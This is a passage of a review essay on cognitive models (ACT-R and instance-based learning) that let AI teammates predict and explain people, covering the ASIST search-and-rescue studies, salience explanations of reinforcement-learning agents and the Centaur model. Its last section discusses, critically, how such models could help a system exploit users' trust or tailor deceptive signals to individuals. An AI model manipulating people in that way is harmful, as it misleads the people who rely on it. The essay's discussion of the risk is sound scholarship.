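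A weaker correlation also does not mean fewer errors. In Study 3, Bendell and colleagues counted a very similar error, victims whom a team had stabilised but not evacuated. Among the teams they analysed, they found no sign that the count differed between teams with an ASI agent, a human advisor and no advisor (p = 0.97).

### How agents compared with human observers

Advice is unlikely to help if the agent misunderstands the people it advises, so the program first tested what agents could infer. In Study 1, Huang and colleagues had three graduate students watch recordings of the players and guess, at set points, which of three kinds of training each player had received. The students were right 61.7 per cent of the time and three agents 64 to 80 per cent, where chance was about 33 per cent. The students also predicted which type of victim the player would rescue next and were right 67.3 per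 cent of the time, compared with 70 to 96 per cent for the agents.

The comparison favored the agents, which received survey answers and a precise log of every event. The students watched video they could not replay, and any victim they missed counted as a wrong prediction. The groups that built the agents also reported their own accuracy, using different methods.

Study 2 was a harder test because players could hold false beliefs about each other's signals. Each player could leave numbered blocks as signs for the others. For two players, block 1 meant "no victim here" and block 2 meant "regular victim here", but the third player's legend reversed these meanings. An agent that understood this should expect the third player to misread a teammate's block and perhaps enter an empty room.

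Freeman and colleagues evaluated six agents on 24 missions that the developers had not seen. The agents had to predict the team's final score, work out which map and which block meanings each player had, and predict whether the player with the odd legend would enter a marked room. They nearly always did better than guessing, but the human observers did better than every agent on all four tasks. The agents were furthest behind on the two tasks that involved false beliefs.

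### Whether the advice helped

In Study 3, 84 teams received text messages from one of six agents, 14 had a human advisor and 15 had no advisor. Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues (2023) report in *Effectiveness of Teamwork-Level Interventions* that even the human advisor did not significantly improve performance. With so few teams, the study could have detected only a large benefit. The 13 teams that worked with Pynadath and colleagues' own agent scored lowest, but they had done worse on tests of game skill beforehand, and this agent intervened less than any other advisor.

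Bendell and colleagues tested whether some teams gained more from an advisor than others. They used surveys and a skills test to rate each team's potential for the task and for teamwork, then compared teams that were low on both with teams that were high on both. The type of advisor had no significant effect on the score overall (p = 0.38), but its effect differed between the two groups (p = 0.019). Weak teams did better with an ASI agent than with no advisor, and gained about as much as they did from a human advisor. Strong teams may have done slightly worse with an agent. This is the most encouraging result for the agents, but it comes from only about half the teams, split across six combinations of team and advisor, some of which had very few teams.

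A later analysis by Jalal-Kamali, Gurney and colleagues (2026), *TRIBE*, suggests the opposite. They sorted 222 missions from Study 3 into eight clusters by what team members talked about. Of the 28 missions without an advisor, 16 fell into the three clusters with the highest average scores, compared with 9 to 15 of the 28 missions for each agent. They conclude that the teams without an advisor were better to begin with. That may be true, but their evidence is what teams said during the missions, when the agents were already advising the other teams. They also find that every agent changed how teams' communication developed, so their analysis can't cleanly separate the quality of the teams from the effect of the advice.

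The content of the messages may help explain the mixed results. Williams, Bendell and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Social Intelligence in Action*, found that teams scored higher when more of the messages they received shared information, for example that five stabilised victims still needed transport (r = 0.32). Teams scored lower when more of the messages were encouragement (r = −0.24). One team received "Keep going! Do your best teamwork" 38 times in 15 minutes.

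Williams, Bendell and colleagues (2023) found in *The Role of Artificial Theory of Mind in Supporting Human-Agent Teaming Interactions* that scores also tended to be lower when agents sent more messages about what they thought was in someone's mind, such as that a player seemed to need help (r = −0.29). But agents that sent more of these messages also sent more messages overall, and the correlation for their share of all messages was only −0.08. Agents may also have written more often to teams that were already struggling. Still, the pattern suggests that an agent should use a model of a player's memory to choose a useful reminder, and need not tell the player about the model.

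In Study 4, teams disposed of bombs and could answer their advisor by choosing from prepared replies. Bendell, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial social intelligence in teamwork*, analysed 1,095 missions, each with one of two ASI advisors. Teams with higher scores rated their own teamwork more highly, but ratings of the advisor hardly depended on the score. Players may not have held the advisor responsible for the result, so users' approval is poor evidence that an agent's advice works. Adam Fouse of Aptima, which worked on the program, told ASU News that the agents' ability to supply the right information at the right time had been "a bit limited" (*Teaching AI about social intelligence through Minecraft*).

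### From individuals to teams

Lebiere and colleagues acknowledge that their two models describe individual performance, not teamwork. The models also don't reason about beliefs. They estimate what a player expects or is likely to forget, and separate AI agents have to work out what those estimates imply. For instance, the load measure can flag a victim whom a player may forget, but it can't detect that a teammate has misread the block beside that victim.

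Their proposed remedy is the joint activity graph, which represents how team members' actions depend on one another, both practically and for information. In Study 3, for example, the medic could stabilise a critical victim only with a teammate nearby. Anyone could then carry the victim out, but the carrier had to know the type of injury to choose the right evacuation point. A graph of this rescue would link the medic's diagnosis to the carrier's choice of evacuation point, and show that the rescue can fail even if each player does their own part well.

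Study 3 already used a graph of task dependencies. An analytic component from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, where two of Lebiere's co-authors work, used it to report changes in what each team member was doing. Pynadath and colleagues' agent treated progress on these joint activities as a sign of good coordination. Lebiere and colleagues leave building such graphs into cognitive models to future work. A model with such a graph might estimate whether the teammate a medic is waiting for still remembers the request.

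## Whether cognitive models make AI teammates more predictable

An AI teammate that can predict a person may still be unpredictable to that person. In *Cognitive Models as a Computational Correlate of Theory of Mind*, Blaha proposes cognitive models as a way for machines to understand people, but leaves open how people should come to understand the machines.

Lebiere and colleagues set three requirements for a machine theory of mind. It should reproduce the full diversity of human thought and behavior, fit an individual from very little data, and explain its predictions in terms of that person's cognitive processes. They argue that IBL models meet the first requirement because different experiences lead to different behavior. Model tracing meets the second, and ACT-R meets the third because its predictions come from known memory mechanisms.

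All three requirements concern the machine's predictions of the person. But Lebiere and colleagues also claim that people can inspect such a model, unlike a black box, and that this improves predictability and ultimately trust. The model represents a person, though, and an AI teammate must also decide what to do with it. In the ASIST program, separate AI agents made that decision. A player who could see how likely they were to forget a victim would still not know whether the agent was about to send a reminder.

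Predictability doesn't always increase trust. Someone who can tell that a machine is about to fail should rely on it less. In *Integrating Cognitive Architectures with Foundation Models*, Thomson and Bastian distinguish trustworthiness, a property of the AI, from trust, a person's willingness to accept risk by handing over some decisions.

### Describing a person and a machine in the same terms

Lebiere's group has also tried to help people understand AI agents by building ACT-R models of the agents themselves. These agents use deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. *Toward a Psychology of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Cognitive Architecture* (Mitsopoulos, Somers and colleagues, 2021) proposes modelling both the user and the agent with the same cognitive mechanisms. Differences between the two models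 could then show what needs to be explained to the user.

An early version used the strategy game StarCraft II. In *Explaining Decisions of a Deep Reinforcement Learner with a Cognitive Architecture*, Somers, Mitsopoulos and colleagues trained an agent to send a soldier to one of two beacons, a green one worth little or an orange one worth more. The agent always clicked on the most valuable beacon in view. When the green beacon lay on the straight path to the orange one, the soldier ran into it and earned the smaller reward, whereas an expert would have gone around it. The researchers wanted to know whether the agent had failed to learn the detour or did not recognise that the path was blocked.

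The researchers gave an ACT-R model up to ten memories of each type of scene. Each memory paired the activity in one layer of the agent's network with the action an expert would take. For a new scene, the model recalled the memory with the most similar network activity and predicted the action stored there. It predicted a detour in 64 per cent of blocked scenes and 51 per cent of open scenes with both beacons. If the network had clearly distinguished blocked paths from open ones, the model would have predicted a detour only when the path was blocked. In a separate analysis, the network's activity for the two types of scene also overlapped completely, so the agent apparently had no concept of blocking.

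This diagnosis is useful, but the model predicted the agent's actions poorly. It got 70 per cent of them right overall and only 45 per cent when both beacons were present. A user who knew that the agent always clicks on the most valuable beacon would have been right every time. Somers and colleagues say they cared less about accuracy than about whether the expert's concepts fitted the agent.

### Which features drive a decision

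The group's later papers use cognitive salience, a measure of how strongly each feature of a situation drives a model's decision. Somers, Mitsopoulos and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive-Level Salience for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, calculate it as the derivative of the blended outcome with respect to the feature, which is the rate at which the outcome changes as the feature changes. In the notation of the earlier equations, the salience of feature $k$ is

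$$S_k = \frac{\partial V}{\partial c_k} = \frac{\mathrm{MP}}{\tau}\sum_i P_i\,x_i\left(\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{Sim}_{ik}}{\partial c_k} - \sum_j P_j\,\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{Sim}_{jk}}{\partial c_k}\right)$$

Here $\mathrm{Sim}_{ik}$ is the similarity between the present value of the feature, $c_k$, and its value in instance $i$. The bracket is positive if increasing the feature raises instance $i$'s similarity to the present situation faster than it raises the average instance's. Instance $i$ then gains weight, which moves the blended outcome towards that instance's outcome.

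If the screen on the COBALT model's first trial shows only that there are two sensors, the model's starting memories of the aid's success (3 seconds, three sensors) and failure (15 seconds, one sensor) have equal weights of 0.5. An extra sensor would raise the similarity of the success by 0.5 and lower that of the failure by 0.5. The salience is therefore 0.5 × 3 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 15 × 0.5 = −3, which means the expected search time falls at a rate of 3 seconds per sensor.

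If the screen also showed data 18.5 hours old, halfway between the ages in the two memories, the salience of age would be only 0.17 seconds per hour. But at these rates, age would change the expected time by 6 seconds over its full range of 35 hours, and the number of sensors would change it by the same amount over its full range of two sensors. A display that ranked features by salience would therefore mislead the user unless it first put them on a common scale.

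Somers and colleagues use an invented example to show how salience might help a user. A faulty machine loads supplies onto a drone for lost hikers but never loads water. For a hiker who doesn't need water, the model predicts that the drone will carry none, which looks like correct behavior. But every feature has zero salience for the water decision, including whether the hiker needs water. A user who saw this could work out that the machine would also leave out water for a hiker who needs it.

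*Cognitive Architectures for Introspecting Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Mitsopoulos, Somers and colleagues, 2020) compares a person with an agent on a 10 × 10 grid where a predator guards a goal. A good strategy is to lure the predator off by standing still two squares away, then slip past it. The researchers recorded 500 games by an expert human player and 500 by the agent, and built a model of each player. The models predicted about 75 per cent of the person's moves and 85 per cent of the agent's. Both players used the lure, but the person approached the predator head-on while the agent preferred to stand diagonally to it. In the model of the agent, the distance to the predator had by far the most influence (salience) on the decision to stand still. The paper doesn't report saliences for the human player. The human data came from the researchers themselves.

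These models of agents are less cognitive than their name suggests. Cranford, Somers and colleagues explain in *Cognitive Salience of Features in Cyber-attacker Decision Making* that earlier salience work on AI agents left out ACT-R's equations for recency and frequency, because there is no reason to expect their memory to decay. XAITK's *Cognitive Models for Common Ground Modeling*, a software guide, describes the method as a k-nearest-neighbour model (one that predicts from the most similar past cases) with extra terms for cognitive effects. The saliences therefore summarise what the agent's behaviour depends on, as general-purpose tools also do. Thomson, Cranford and Lebiere compare salience with one such tool, SHAP, on network-intrusion data in *Investigating Cognitive Salience and SHAPley Values for Model Explainability*, and find that salience scales better than the SHAP methods designed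 for decision trees. ACT-R has more to add when the model represents a person, because human memory does decay.

### Whether users could predict the agent

The two StarCraft papers by Somers and colleagues and the 2020 gridworld paper did not measure whether users became better at predicting the agent or trusted it more. The displays were prototypes. To support the claim that inspection leads to trust, Lebiere and colleagues cite several papers, including Cranford and colleagues' salience paper, but that paper examines which features drive an attacker's choices in the data-theft game, not whether anyone could predict an AI.

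A direct test would be to show some users the saliences and others only the agent's behavior, and ask both groups to predict what the agent will do in new situations. Researchers have run similar tests with other explanations of game-playing agents. A benefit is far from certain, because on average people make only slightly better decisions when an AI's advice comes with an explanation than when it comes alone. Thomson, who worked on the StarCraft and gridworld models, and Bastian complain that too much effort goes into developing explanations without understanding what users need.

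### Other ways for a machine to predict people

The evidence is stronger that cognitive models help machines predict people, but other methods can do this too. Bayesian theory of mind infers a person's goals from their actions. Suppose half of rescuers put critical victims first and half treat everyone. If 80 per cent of the first group would walk past a regular victim, but only 20 per cent of the second group would, then a rescuer who does so is 80 per cent likely to be putting critical victims first. Schröder, Heinrich and Kopp (2025), in *Towards fluid human-agent collaboration*, note that the method assumes rational behavior and that the calculations quickly become unmanageable in complex environments.

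Rabinowitz and colleagues took a different approach in 2018, using a neural network to observe other agents. According to Blaha, it reduces behavior to sequences of states and actions and looks for patterns in them. She objects that such an observer has no specific representation of a human mind. Nguyen and Gonzalez built an observer from IBL instead. As Lebiere and colleagues describe it, it watches an agent move in a gridworld and predicts the agent's next step and preferred goal. Unlike Lebiere's own models, it also handles the Sally–Anne test of false beliefs, which requires predicting that someone will look for an object where she left it because she doesn't know it has been moved.

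The most serious new rival is Centaur, which Binz and colleagues presented in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.1 on 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. According to *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026), Centaur matched human behavior better than existing cognitive models across a range of tasks, including some outside its training data.

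This weakens Lebiere and colleagues' claim that cognitive models need only a small fraction of the data that machine learning needs to fit an individual. Centaur needed a huge amount of data to train, but it can predict a new person's choices without further training if its prompt includes a record of their earlier ones. IBL models use a person's history in much the same way. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), a model with only 0.6 billion parameters matched a reproduction of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur on people outside the training data, though larger models still did better on unfamiliar experiments. Cognitive models are therefore more likely to save data when the task is new than when only the person is new.

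Centaur imitates people less convincingly when it has no real person's choices to follow. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) had it choose repeatedly between two options, one rewarded 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. The odds swapped after 50 trials. People usually switch within several trials, but in some runs Centaur never did. On a card-sorting test outside its training data, it predicted people's choices less well than a model designed for that test, and it made many more errors than people when it played by itself.

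Namazova and colleagues point out that a rule predicting that people will repeat their last choice can look accurate, because people seldom switch. The same caution applies to the traced IBL model in search and rescue, where predicting the player's most common choice did nearly as well. In Lebiere's favor, the COBALT and data-theft models also ran on their own and still came close to people's average behavior.

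One notable success for Centaur is that it reproduced the range of human strategies in a two-step planning task, from planning ahead to repeating whatever choices were rewarded. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) acknowledges this result but stresses that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for planning ahead.

Language models without this extra training are less reliable stand-ins for people. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that most of the models outscored people on decision-making tests, and that on a gambling task they learned faster and chose more consistently. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) found that language models and people both underweighted rare events, but for different reasons. The language models reacted much more strongly to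 the latest outcomes. An AI teammate that assumed people learn this way could predict their average behavior correctly and still misjudge what someone will do after a failure.

Lebiere's approach has its clearest advantage on the third requirement, explanation. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behavior without proposing cognitive mechanisms, and *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) cautions that matching human choices does not show that a language model decides the way people do. Researchers can trace an IBL model's prediction to particular memories, such as two recent failures of the aid. They can explain a Bayesian model's prediction in terms of goals and beliefs, but the model needs an additional component to represent forgetting. The approaches can also be used together, as when researchers used Centaur's predictions as a target while improving an interpretable model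 of a task.

### A test with human partners

Predicting a partner helps a team only if it leads to better joint decisions. Seow, Heidari and Gonzalez, in *Facilitating Human-AI Coordination through Computational Theory of Mind*, tested this in 2025 with a game in which a medic and a firefighter each choose one of two rooms in a burning building without communicating. Sometimes they rescue more people in the same room and sometimes in different rooms. One AI partner learned only from its own choices and the team's results. Another also had an IBL model of its partner, updated by model tracing, which it used to predict the partner's room before choosing the best room for itself given that prediction.

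The predicting agent did better than the simpler agent in simulations where its partner was also an IBL model, but it had no advantage with people. Among the 194 participants in the analysis, teams with the predicting agent scored 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, and teams with the simpler agent scored 0.65. Random partners led to a score of 0.54 and optimal partners to 0.86, so there was plenty of room for improvement.

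The likely reason is that the model, with its default settings, matched people's choices at most 65 per cent of the time, when guessing would match about half. Seow and colleagues fitted five settings to each person, and agreement reached 80 per cent by the fifth of 30 blocks. This figure is optimistic because they chose the settings to maximise agreement with the same choices. When they replayed people's recorded choices, the fitted model did help the predicting agent in rounds where the partners should separate, but a recording can't react to what its partner does. Cai, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Cognitive AI*, report better coordination in recent victim-rescue simulations, but the live experiment did not confirm this improvement.

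The result casts doubt on the idea that the same settings can work for everybody, with each person's history accounting for the differences between them. It doesn't show whether people can predict an AI teammate, because the participants never saw what their partner chose.

### Combining ACT-R with language models

In 2023, Thomson and Bastian proposed using cognitive architectures and language models to make up for each other's weaknesses. A language model could supply the broad knowledge that an ACT-R model lacks, while the ACT-R model could predict what a particular user needs and guide the prompts. They also suggest that the ACT-R model might catch the language model's false statements, though they call this mostly speculation. Lebiere has worked with Thomson for years but is not an author of this proposal.

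*Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) describes two early attempts by other groups to combine language models with ACT-R. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on decisions made by an ACT-R expert model. Bajaj and colleagues used a language model to turn ordinary text into structured knowledge for ACT-R to reason with. As described there, neither group tested whether the combination makes an AI easier for a teammate to predict.

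### Features, options and manipulation

Modellers choose the features of these models by hand, so salience can rank only the features they chose. If the StarCraft agent had been reacting to something that nobody listed, the display would have attributed its behavior to other features. Comparing the agent's network activity across scenes partly addresses this, because it can show that an expert's concept doesn't fit, but it doesn't identify what the agent uses instead. Learned features would avoid the hand-picking, but they would lack the plain names that make an explanation readable.

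Most of the tasks also offer very few options, such as two helpers, two rooms or six computers. In reply, Thomson and Bastian point to an ACT-R model that learned to play backgammon at a human level from only hundreds of games. They concede that instance-based models need some way to discard or merge memories as they accumulate. Large sets of actions are also a problem. For a drone with 15 movements, Somers and colleagues numbered the movements and blended the numbers, which gave 6.8, or movement 7 after rounding. The model would also predict movement 7 if its memories were split evenly between movements 2 and 12, even if the drone had never made movement 7. The gridworld model avoids this problem by estimating each action separately, but this takes more computation.

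A more troubling objection is that a model able to predict when someone will trust a machine can also help to exploit that trust. Lebiere's cyber-defence research already uses models of people to choose deceptive signals that suit the individual. It targets attackers to protect a network, but the method would work on ordinary users as well. A company could use it to find when customers are most likely to accept bad advice. Lebiere and colleagues list shaping human behavior among the uses of personalised models.

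The same predictions could protect users, for instance by letting an aid warn someone who is about to rely on it wrongly. Which use prevails depends largely on whether developers reward the system for better team results or for being used more. Inspection would help expose manipulation, but only if users or independent auditors can see both the model and the rules by which the AI acts on its predictions.
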